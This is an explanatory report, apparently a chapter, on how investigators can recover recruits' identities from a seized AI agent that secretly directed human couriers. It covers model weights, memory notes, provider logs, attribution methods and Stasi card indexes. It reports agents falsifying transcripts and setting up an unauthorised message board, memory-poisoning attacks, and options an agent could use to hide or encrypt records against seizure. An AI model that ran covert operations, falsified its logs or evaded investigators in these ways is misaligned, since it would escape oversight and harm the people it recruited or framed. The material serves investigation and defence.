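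Investigators also need the right release for comparison, and the name on a download does not guarantee that they have it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that public copies of the model Pythia-2.8B contained identical weights under different labels. The researchers noticed because their software computed a checksum of each file's weights and stopped when two matched.

A perfect match does not cover adapters or memory tables that the harness loads separately, so investigators should check the harness's settings and start-up commands for them.

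### Asking with the stores removed

The removal test compares the model's answers with and without the agent's records. Using a rebuilt copy of the system, investigators first send the model a question with nothing else in the context. They should bypass the harness for this step because it may insert notes into the standing instructions. They then add one store at a time and ask the question again, running each version more than once.

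Suppose they ask who collects parcels from the Mill Street locker and get these invented results:

| What the model can use besides the question | Answers that name Agnes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Daily notes | 19 of 20 |
| Transcripts | 18 of 20 |
| Contacts database | 0 of 20 |
| All three stores | 20 of 20 |
| All except the daily notes | 18 of 20 |

The notes and the transcripts can each supply the name. Someone who only removed the notes from the complete system would see the score drop from 20 to 18 and might conclude that the notes hardly mattered. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, avoid this mistake by measuring separately whether a piece of text is sufficient and whether it is necessary:

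sufficiency = (A_only − A_none) / (A_all − A_none)

necessity = (A_all − A_without) / (A_all − A_none)

Each A is the share of answers that are correct when the system is given only that text, no text, all of the text, or everything except that text. The daily notes score 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.10 for necessity.

The zeros can also mislead. The contacts database might list Agnes under a nickname, or the search might have missed her, so investigators should check the database directly. The zero in the top row does not prove that the weights contain nothing about her, because the model may produce a name only in response to a particular cue. Investigators who have already matched the weights to a public release do not need to rely on that zero.

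### When the notes and the weights contain the same fact

Removing a note does not remove what training put into the weights. If an operator trained a model on Agnes's details and also kept them in a file, the model may give the same answer with or without the file.

Trinh and colleagues tested how badly this affects context attribution, a family of methods that score each passage in the context by how much it contributed to an answer. They trained adapters on cybersecurity documents, then gave the models 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the training documents and three from documents the models had not seen. The researchers used the scores from four attribution methods to judge whether each passage's content was also in the weights. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The methods were not designed for this task,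 so a purpose-built one might do better.

Unlike an ordinary user, an investigator can put the same questions to the original public model. If the seized model names Agnes without access to any notes and the public model never does, extra training is the likely reason.

Investigators could also change "Holub" to "Holm" in a copy of the notes. If the model still answers "Holub", the name must also be stored somewhere else. If it answers "Holm", the answer came from the notes, but "Holub" may still be in the weights. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models short texts that contradicted well-known facts about 995 public figures, for example by describing a celebrity as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. The models recognised nearly all the names, yet in the main experiment they never gave the remembered fact instead of the one in the text.

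Measurements of a model's internal activations can sometimes show whether an answer came from its weights or from the text it was given. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, first asked three models about names from Wikipedia without showing them the articles. Each model could recall roughly half. The researchers then deleted every mention of the recalled names from the passages, so the model had to answer from its weights, and left the other names in. A small classifier that read the activations identified the source with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1, compared with about 0.67 for classifiers that read only the passage. Each example offered only one source, so the score does not show how well the classifier would work if a note and the weights both contained Agnes's name.

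Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's activations with and without a passage in the context to test whether the passage had been in the training data. They used Wikipedia text from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen, and from after January 2018, which they treated as unseen. Given one passage of each kind, the method would pick the older one about 84 per cent of the time on average across nine models, compared with 55 to 60 per cent for methods based on how predictable the text was to the model. However, the signal collapsed on another test set, and Yu and colleagues stress that the method cannot certify the source of any single answer. A passage can be in the training data without being the reason for what a model writes.

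### Which note led to a decision?

Investigators may want to know which of several thousand notes caused an agent to do something. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this when an attacker has poisoned the agent's memory. The attacker plants false records through ordinary conversation and the harness saves them, so the attacker never touches the files.

Suppose that one of the recruits wanted to shift the blame and got the agent to save a note that Agnes gives the orders. Asked who is in charge, the agent names her. MemAudit would replay that question with one note missing each time and calculate

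influence(m) = h(answer with all notes) − h(answer without note m)

where h is 1 if the answer names Agnes as the leader and 0 if it does not. If removing the planted note changes the answer, its influence is 1 − 0 = 1. If the recruit planted two such notes, removing either one leaves the other, so both score 1 − 1 = 0.

To catch cases like this, MemAudit also checks for notes that contradict others on the same subject. If a dozen notes described Agnes as a courier who takes instructions, the planted ones would stand out. The final ranking weights influence at 60 per cent and contradiction at 40 per cent.

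In one test, poisoned notes made an agent running on GPT-4o answer certain multiple-choice questions wrongly 70 per cent of the time. The attack stopped working after MemAudit deleted the notes it ranked most suspicious. Deleting the same number of notes at random left the attack's success rate at 74 per cent. Ranking notes by influence alone left it at 32 per cent, and by contradiction alone at 46 per cent. In a second test, poisoned notes steered a shopping agent towards a particular brand, and MemAudit cut the attack's success rate from 83.3 per cent to zero.

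The attacker's notes made up 15 to 20 per cent of the memory in those tests. When their share was raised to a quarter, 60 per cent of attacks on the question-answering agent still worked after the audit, and at half, 90 per cent did. By then the false notes supported one another and no longer looked unusual. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an older copy of the memory in such cases.

MemAudit finds notes that influence an answer, whether or not they are true. A true note that Agnes gives the orders would have the same influence score as a false one. Investigators also need a log of which notes the agent retrieved, or a system that can repeat the search. If the agent has falsified its transcripts, as some of OpenAI's agents did, the replay may start from an event that never happened.

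### Why a model without notes still produces names

Language models often give confident answers to questions about people who do not exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices, using 110 questions built on a false premise, such as asking for a property of something that does not exist. The model invented an answer 69.1 per cent of the time, and it refused only 0.7 per cent of questions that did have an answer. An adapter trained to remember contacts can also invent details about them.

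The wording of a question affects how often a model invents an answer. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six models gave invented answers 33.4 per cent of the time when the researchers asked what a non-existent thing was, but only 16.2 per cent of the time when they asked whether it existed. "Have you any information about an Agnes Holub?" may therefore be a safer question than "Who is Agnes Holub?" The rates varied between models, from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. Models that often declined to answer questions about invented things tended to decline more often about real ones too, so "I don't know" is only weak evidence that a model holds nothing about a person.

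Public figures are another source of names and details. If one of the couriers shares a singer's name, the model may attribute details of the singer's life to him. Wang and Song gave GPT-5.6 Luna texts that mentioned a famous name but not the person's work, such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden," and told it to use only the text. The model supplied the celebrity's occupation anyway in 17 per cent of cases, but never did so for invented names. Almost all the details it added about occupation, age and country were true of the celebrity, so an investigator who looked them up would find them correct and might trust them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not make this mistake.

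GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the occupation more often under pressure. It did so 25.7 per cent of the time when the instructions warned that inaccurate workers would lose their place on the project, and 29.3 per cent of the time when they promised a bonus for specific answers. Adding a sentence reminding the model that the person might only share a celebrity's name reduced the rate to zero. Threatening a seized agent or offering it rewards for names could similarly produce more unfounded details.

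The details in an answer may also come from the question itself. "Did Agnes Holub collect your parcels?" puts Agnes and the parcels in the context, so the model could have copied those details into the answer "Yes, Agnes Holub collected parcels for me." Investigators should ask for something the question does not mention, such as her locker number, and check the answer against another record.

### How often do models recognise people who don't exist?

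Current models sometimes claim to recognise invented people even when the instructions forbid guessing. For each public figure, Wang and Song created up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by about one letter, and one unrelated invention. They then asked the models whether they recognised a specific real person by each name.

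| Model | Public figures recognised | Unrelated invented names recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% |

Some of the recognitions counted as false may be real, because an invented name could still match someone obscure, even though the researchers excluded names that belonged to well-documented people.

Asking for a fact almost eliminates the problem. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about thousands of people, companies and products. A model got credit only if it stated a specific, correct fact that was not in the question and could not easily be guessed. On average, no more than 2 per cent of models got credit for an invented person. Li and Shi had reference answers to check against, but investigators looking for unknown recruits would have to find theirs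 in payment records or messages.

The same strict rule misses people who are in the training data. Only about 9 per cent of the models could give a fact about a typical person listed as an author of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a public document about that model. Li and Shi think this is because those names appear mostly in one long list. An operator's list of recruits might leave an equally faint trace, so a model's failure to recognise Agnes would not rule her out as a recruit.

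### Can the model report where its answer came from?

The evidence so far does not justify relying on models' accounts of their own knowledge. Li and Shi showed models pairs of names and asked which one they recognised better. The models' rankings followed how widely known each name was among all 36 models. Among the people a model knew, its rankings had almost no relation to which person it had answered questions about better. A model would probably rank a minor politician above Agnes whether or not someone had trained it on her. However, the models almost never chose an invented person over someone they knew.

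Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines a model's answer when someone asks for its source. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is. After each answer, they asked whether it had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Before asking, they edited the KV cache:

- When they removed or replaced the part that came from the document, the reported source never changed.
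- When they replaced the part that came from the question and answer with the same part from another conversation, the reported source always changed to match that conversation. The words of the question and answer were identical in both.

The reports therefore depended on something the model had stored while answering, not just on rereading the document. They were more than guesses made afterwards, but that does not make them reliable. When the document said that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported the document as their source, although they gave the same answer without it. The stored activations might show only that supporting text was available, not that the model needed it.

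The KV cache from a decision in March will normally be gone by June, so an agent questioned in June could not draw on what the model stored while making that decision.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives broader reasons to doubt models' self-reports. In some earlier experiments, a program could largely predict the correct report from the input alone, so a model could score well without any access to its own workings. In others, researchers altered a model's activations and asked whether it noticed, but models often gave the same report when only the prompt had changed.

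### A foil test with invented numbers

A foil test measures how often a model claims to recognise people who had nothing to do with the operation. Investigators mix suspects' names with foils, which are invented or unconnected names, and ask about each name in a separate session with the same wording and an empty context. The foils should resemble the suspects' names in language, gender and rarity. If the suspects have Czech names and the foils have English ones, a difference in the results may only reflect how familiar the model is with each language.

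Suppose the operation was larger than the one described so far, and payment records have tied 40 suspects to the agent. The model claims to recognise 30 of the 40 suspects (75 per cent) and 24 of 40 foils (60 per cent). Investigators then ask about Petr, who has a 10 per cent chance of having worked for the agent based on other evidence, and the model claims to recognise him too.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

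new odds = old odds × (recognition rate for recruits ÷ recognition rate for foils)

A probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying 1/9 by 0.75/0.60 gives odds of 0.139, or a probability of about 12 per cent. The model's answer therefore raises the probability by only about 2 percentage points, even though the model recognised three-quarters of the known recruits.

If the model had recognised only 2 of the 40 foils, the odds would be 1/9 × 0.75/0.05 = 1.67, a probability of about 63 per cent. If it had recognised foils at the 19.9 per cent rate that Wang and Song measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the probability would be about 30 per cent.

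Forty foils are too few for a precise answer. If a model recognises 2 of 40, its true rate of recognising foils could reasonably be anywhere from 0.6 to 17 per cent, which puts Petr's probability between 33 and 93 per cent. Even if it recognised none, the true rate could be about 7 per cent. Names are easy to invent, so investigators could use thousands of foils.

This calculation works only if the 40 suspects are confirmed recruits. If each of them also had only a 10 per cent chance of being involved, about four would be recruits, and an investigator could not tell from the 30 recognitions how often the model recognises a recruit.

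Recognition can also have an innocent explanation. The training data might include a landlord, a customer or somebody the agent considered hiring but rejected. Investigators should add any such people they can find to the foils. They should also run the test on the original public model, because a name that both models recognise probably came from the public model's training.

### What a false accusation costs

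Small error rates produce many false accusations when investigators ask about a lot of people. Suppose they give the model the names of 1,000 local residents, ten of whom worked for the agent. With the better of the two foil results, the model would flag seven or eight recruits and about 50 people who had nothing to do with the agent, so nearly nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent.

If the name is wrong, an innocent person could be searched, arrested or fired, and could remain under suspicion because nobody can show why the model produced it. The police would lose time, and the real courier might hear about the arrest and destroy her phone. Even a correct name does not prove guilt, since someone who collected parcels for the agent may have thought it was an ordinary job.

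How sure investigators should be before accusing someone depends on how bad they consider a false accusation compared with missing a recruit. If a false accusation is k times as bad, an accusation is justified only when its probability of being right exceeds k/(k + 1). William Blackstone, an 18th-century English jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With k = 10, the threshold is about 91 per cent, and Petr's 63 per cent is well below it.

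Checking whether the agent ever paid Petr needs much less certainty, because it does him little harm. To get from 63 to 91 per cent, investigators would need further evidence that is six times as likely to turn up for a recruit as for anyone else. A payment record could easily be that strong, but a second answer about Petr from the same model would not be, because the model could repeat the same mistake.

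## Would an AI that expected to be seized store the names elsewhere?

An AI that expected to be seized might avoid keeping a readable list of names on its own machine. But it would still need Agnes Holub's details whenever she wrote, and the alternatives to an ordinary file are less reliable or leave copies with somebody else. The OALABS and Cisco Talos cases are weak evidence about an agent that planned ahead, because the operators in them were careless.

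An agent can also only choose between places it controls. On OpenClaw, for example, the software saves transcripts and senders' account IDs, and an agent could not stop this without controlling the harness.

### How the four places compare

| | Weights | Context | Local files | Remote store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Unreliable, with invented details | Good for a short list | Good if the search finds the entry | The same as local files, while the connection works |
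| Changing a phone number | Needs more training | Needs one new line | Needs one new line | Needs one new line |
| Sharing between copies of the agent | Every copy has to load the new weights | None, unless the harness passes the text on | Only copies with access to the machine | Any copy with the login |
| Destruction | Deleting the adapter may leave the training data | Disappears when the power goes off | Deleting a note may leave other versions of it | Possible from a distance, but the host may have backups |
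| Other traces | Datasets, training logs, older adapters | Text in RAM and in the provider's logs | Search indexes, transcripts | The host's account, payment and connection records |

Weights are an attractive place to hide names because nobody can open them and read one. But the best adapters in Fang and colleagues' tests answered only about 60 per cent of questions correctly. Getting one digit of Agnes's phone number wrong could be worse for a secret operation than having no record of her, because the agent could send her instructions to a stranger, who might show them to the police.

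The context has room for 40 profiles, which would disappear if investigators cut the power or the machine crashed. If the machine had a 1 per cent chance of crashing on any given day, an agent that kept the profiles only in its context would have an 84 per cent chance of losing them at least once in 182 days.

Files survive a crash, but they are hard to erase completely. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one item in an agent's memory can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, shared stores and audit records. If the agent deleted its note about Agnes, her name might still be in a summary of the week's deliveries.

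A remote store would keep the names off the seized machine, and another copy of the agent could keep using the store. That copy could also delete everything, so investigators who find an address or login for such a store should immediately ask its host to preserve the data. The host may also know who opened the account and which machines connected to it.

### Do many copies need a shared record?

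If many copies of an agent work with the same people, they probably need a record that all of them can read, because copies with identical weights do not automatically see one another's contexts. Suppose 16 copies answer messages and each message goes to one of them at random. The copy that receives Agnes's next message has a 1 in 16 chance of having handled her previous one. Without a shared record, it might pay her twice for the same errand or send her to a locker that another copy had already found full.

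Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a lawful project with 16 agents. They wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. It took nearly 2,000 sessions and came to 100,000 lines of code. Slides from a course at UT Austin explain how the agents avoided doing the same work twice:

1. An agent adds a small file to the shared code repository to claim a task.
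2. If another agent has already claimed that task, the two files conflict and the later agent has to try again.
3. The agent does the work and merges it with the others' changes.
4. It deletes the file to release the task.

Files and ordinary software coordinated the steps, with no model scheduling them. A recruiter could coordinate errands the same way, keeping a file for each delivery in progress. Investigators would learn from these files who was doing what on the day of the seizure.

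Carlini's agents had the shared repository from the start, so the project shows that such a record works but not that agents need one. The agents at OpenAI are better evidence that they do, because they set up their message board without permission when they were supposed to work alone.

The copies would have less need for a shared record under other arrangements. The 16 copies could divide the 40 people among themselves, so that each dealt with two or three and never needed the others' notes. A single long-lived copy could keep all the profiles in its context, at the risk of losing them in a crash. Or every copy could load the same trained adapter, which would give them a common memory without a shared file of readable names.

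A shared adapter would suit facts that seldom change, such as a courier's name, but it would be much worse for keeping track of events as they happen. If one copy sent Agnes on an errand at noon, the others would not learn of it until someone had trained a new adapter and each copy had loaded it. The argument for a shared record is therefore stronger for tasks than for names, which the investigators want most.

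However, an agent that uses an adapter still has to contact people. If all its copies log in to one messaging account, the account's contacts and chat history are a shared record, even if the agent never writes its own list.

### Encrypted records and their keys

Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key, a long secret number. It would protect a list of names on a seized disk, but the agent needs to read the list whenever it deals with someone, so it must be able to get the key.

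The key could be in the running machine's RAM, which investigators may be able to copy. It could be on another server, and investigators would then have to find that server or get help from the company hosting it. A human accomplice could also type the key in by hand. The agent could not then restart without that person, and investigators would have someone to question.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a lawful system that separates data from keys. OpenAI is developing an option in which it stores business customers' content in encrypted form, but only the customers control the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy. Investigators who obtained the stored content from OpenAI would still need the customer's key to read it, and they would look for that key in the customer's own systems.

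Encrypting the list does not hide it from the model. The harness has to decrypt Agnes's entry before adding it to the context, and if another company runs the model, that company receives the readable text. An ordinary harness may also save the decrypted entry in its transcript.

An operator might train the key into the model's weights. Investigators would then have a stronger reason to examine the model, although they would need every digit of the key. But the harness would also need the key to open the file, so the model would have to output it, and the key could end up in a transcript.

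### East Germany's separate indexes

An agent could also store names separately from activities. Its notes would use only the code name "Heron", and a file kept somewhere else would link that code name to Agnes's Telegram account.

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, the HVA, organised its card files in a similar way. The HVA was part of the Stasi, the country's security ministry. Müller-Enbergs and Friis (2012), in *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality*, describe three kinds of record, which shared a registration number. If Agnes had been an HVA agent, her entries might have looked like this:

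| Record | Invented entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Person card (F 16) | Agnes Holub, personal details, no. 1234 | Whether she was an agent |
| Operation card (F 22) | No. 1234, an operation to run an agent | Her name |
| Statistical sheet | No. 1234, "Heron", motive and year of recruitment | Her real name |

Matching the numbers brought the records together but could still leave it unclear who the agent was. In *Die Entschlüsselung der Akte „Rosenholz“* (2005), published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Müller-Enbergs explains that one operation usually covered several people, of whom only one was normally the agent. The others could be people the HVA was merely interested in. The surviving person cards include about 157,000 West Germans and West Berliners, but the HVA had only about 6,000 agents in West Germany over its whole history, so treating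 the cards as a list of spies would have misidentified about 96 per cent of these people.

Finland's security police made a mistake of this kind when they misread the records on an agent called "Pekka" and publicly accused Alpo Rusi, an ambassador. Müller-Enbergs and Friis write that Pekka was probably Rusi's older brother. Rusi won a slander case against the Finnish state.

A code name was not enough to identify an agent either, without the matching person card. The police learned early on that someone code-named "Topas" was passing NATO secrets to East Germany, but despite an extensive investigation they could not identify him until they had access to the card files. In July 1993 they arrested Rainer Rupp, who had smuggled out at least 1,047 secret documents.

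The HVA had tried to destroy these records. Its officers began shredding files in November 1989, filling about a hundred trucks with the paper, and spent months removing their cards from the ministry's central archive. But the service had put the cards on microfilm as a backup, and a copy reached the CIA, though nobody has established exactly how. An agent's backups could likewise preserve data that had been deleted elsewhere.

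The copy was missing all surnames from "La" to "Li", except for a few double-barrelled ones. Software used to make the scanned cards clearer sometimes changed a digit in a registration number, which could break the link between a person and an operation. Investigators who copy an agent's database should therefore keep the original identifiers unchanged.

Although the Stasi was very secretive, it kept the indexes because it needed to look people up in its daily work. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the German archives' online collection, the indexes let staff check anyone's relationship to the ministry. In 1989 the main indexes at headquarters contained more than 18 million cards.

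HVA staff also followed a directive, available on Stasi-Mediathek, to record the source's registration number and code name on a form that accompanied each piece of information. Those forms gave researchers another set of records to match. Investigators could use an AI recruiter's payment records in a similar way if those records contained the same labels as its notes. Software can match 40 such labels in seconds, so splitting the records protects the names only until investigators have all the parts.

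### Model providers' logs

How long a model provider keeps the text of each request depends on the service and the customer's agreement. These were the main rules in late 2026, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Anthropic's *Covered Models*:

| Service | Usual retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can have their content left out |
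| OpenAI API, saved conversations, uploaded files and vector stores | Until the customer deletes them | Some deleted items remain for another 30 days |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Up to two years for content flagged as breaking the rules |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | A temporary zero-retention option for some business customers |

The rules for ordinary chat accounts are different from those for the API, the connection through which a harness sends requests to a model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that the company removes a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days. If the user has allowed training on their chats, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years without details that identify the user.

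Anthropic requires data retention for its most capable models because some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to detect the same patterns without keeping customers' text where its staff can read it. An agent's choice of provider could therefore determine whether a readable copy of its requests survives.

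Thirty days of logs would span only about a sixth of the hypothetical six-month operation, but they could contain older text because harnesses resend it. A request from yesterday may include something Agnes wrote five weeks ago. If the agent loaded all 40 profiles every day, a single logged request could contain all 40 names. Someone who ran one errand in March and never had a profile would probably be missing from the logs by June.

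Investigators may also need to ask more than one provider. OpenAI's 30-day logs cover the embedding service that OpenClaw uses by default, so OpenAI could have notes about Agnes even if another company runs the agent's model. An agent that ran both its model and its search software on its own hardware would avoid these logs, but investigators might then seize the hardware.

Courts can extend retention without the customer's agreement. In May 2025, as Willison describes, a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and data from paying API customers. Most of those customers had nothing to do with the case. In January 2026 another judge upheld a requirement that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).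 An agent that relied on a 30-day limit could not be sure its provider would keep to it.

### A warrant for a ChatGPT user's records

US investigators have already used a model provider's records to look for a suspect. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses what Forbes called the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. The administrator of several websites that distributed child abuse material had mentioned to an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had described some of his prompts and the answers.

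Investigators obtained a warrant for the account behind those exchanges, seeking its other conversations, associated names and addresses, and payment data. OpenAI apparently responded with a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect. The spreadsheet's contents are not public, so nobody outside the case can tell how much it helped the investigation.

Investigators with Agnes's phone could try something similar. A long message from the recruiter might be a model's exact output, and the provider might be able to find the account that produced it. Pfefferkorn notes that it is unclear how well OpenAI can search for a prompt or response without knowing the account. OpenAI's policy also requires a request for data to include enough information to identify the account unambiguously.

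The provider normally needs a legal order before it discloses anything. OpenAI (2025) requires US authorities to have a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent, except in emergencies. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that both prompts and responses count as the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act, the US law on access to stored messages. When logs are kept for only 30 days, investigators could lose the evidence if the legal process is slow.

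### Recruits' phones, messages and payments

An agent that directs people has to communicate with them, which creates records it cannot fully control. A messaging company may know which accounts the agent contacted and when. If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company cannot read them, but the recipient can, and the recipient's phone may hold the whole conversation. A payment company has its own record of any money the agent sent.

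The more people the agent recruits, the harder it is to delete every copy. If each of the 40 recruits had a 90 per cent chance of deleting all the agent's messages, there would still be a 98.5 per cent chance that at least one kept something. This assumes that they act independently, which might not be true if the agent told everyone to delete their messages on the same day.

Those phones would be hard to find, because investigators would first need to know who the recruits were. If they identified one recruit, such as Agnes, her phone would show the account that had messaged her, and the messaging company's records might connect that account to other people. Payments from the same source could lead to more. But if the agent had used a separate account for each person, Agnes's phone might lead only to her.

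Some of these companies will have kept less than investigators hope. According to OpenAI's documentation, outside tools and services follow their own retention rules when an agent sends them data. A payment record could outlast the model provider's log of the request, while a small delivery service might have kept nothing.

### Forged memories and false identities

A hidden record may also contain planted entries. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested attacks by someone who can write to an agent's memory. They forged entries that looked like the agent's own record of past decisions, with false labels for source and reliability. Agents without defences accepted the forgeries in up to 100 per cent of trials.

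Several entries that agree may all be false, because the forged entries in these tests cited one another. The researchers also built a filter, which reduced the attack's success rate to as low as zero and rejected none of 326 genuine records. But they designed both the attack and the filter, and did not test the filter against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

Companies already try to plant memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that contain hidden instructions to remember a company as a trusted source. Its researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These prompts were meant as advertising, but a rival, a recruit or the agent itself could add a false name to a recruiter's memory for a more serious purpose.

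The HVA's card files also contained false identities, perhaps about 17,000 cards by Müller-Enbergs's estimate. Some used the details of real West Germans without their knowledge, so a genuine card with a real person's name and address could lead to someone who had never dealt with the service.

Lin and colleagues argue that a memory system has to record an entry's source when it stores the entry. If an agent's harness did not do this, investigators might be unable to tell whether a note about Agnes came from her, another recruit or the agent. They would have to check the note against outside records, as they would a transcript they did not trust. A payment to Agnes would be evidence of contact, but an agent could also pay an innocent person to create a false trail, so investigators would still need to find out what the payment was for.
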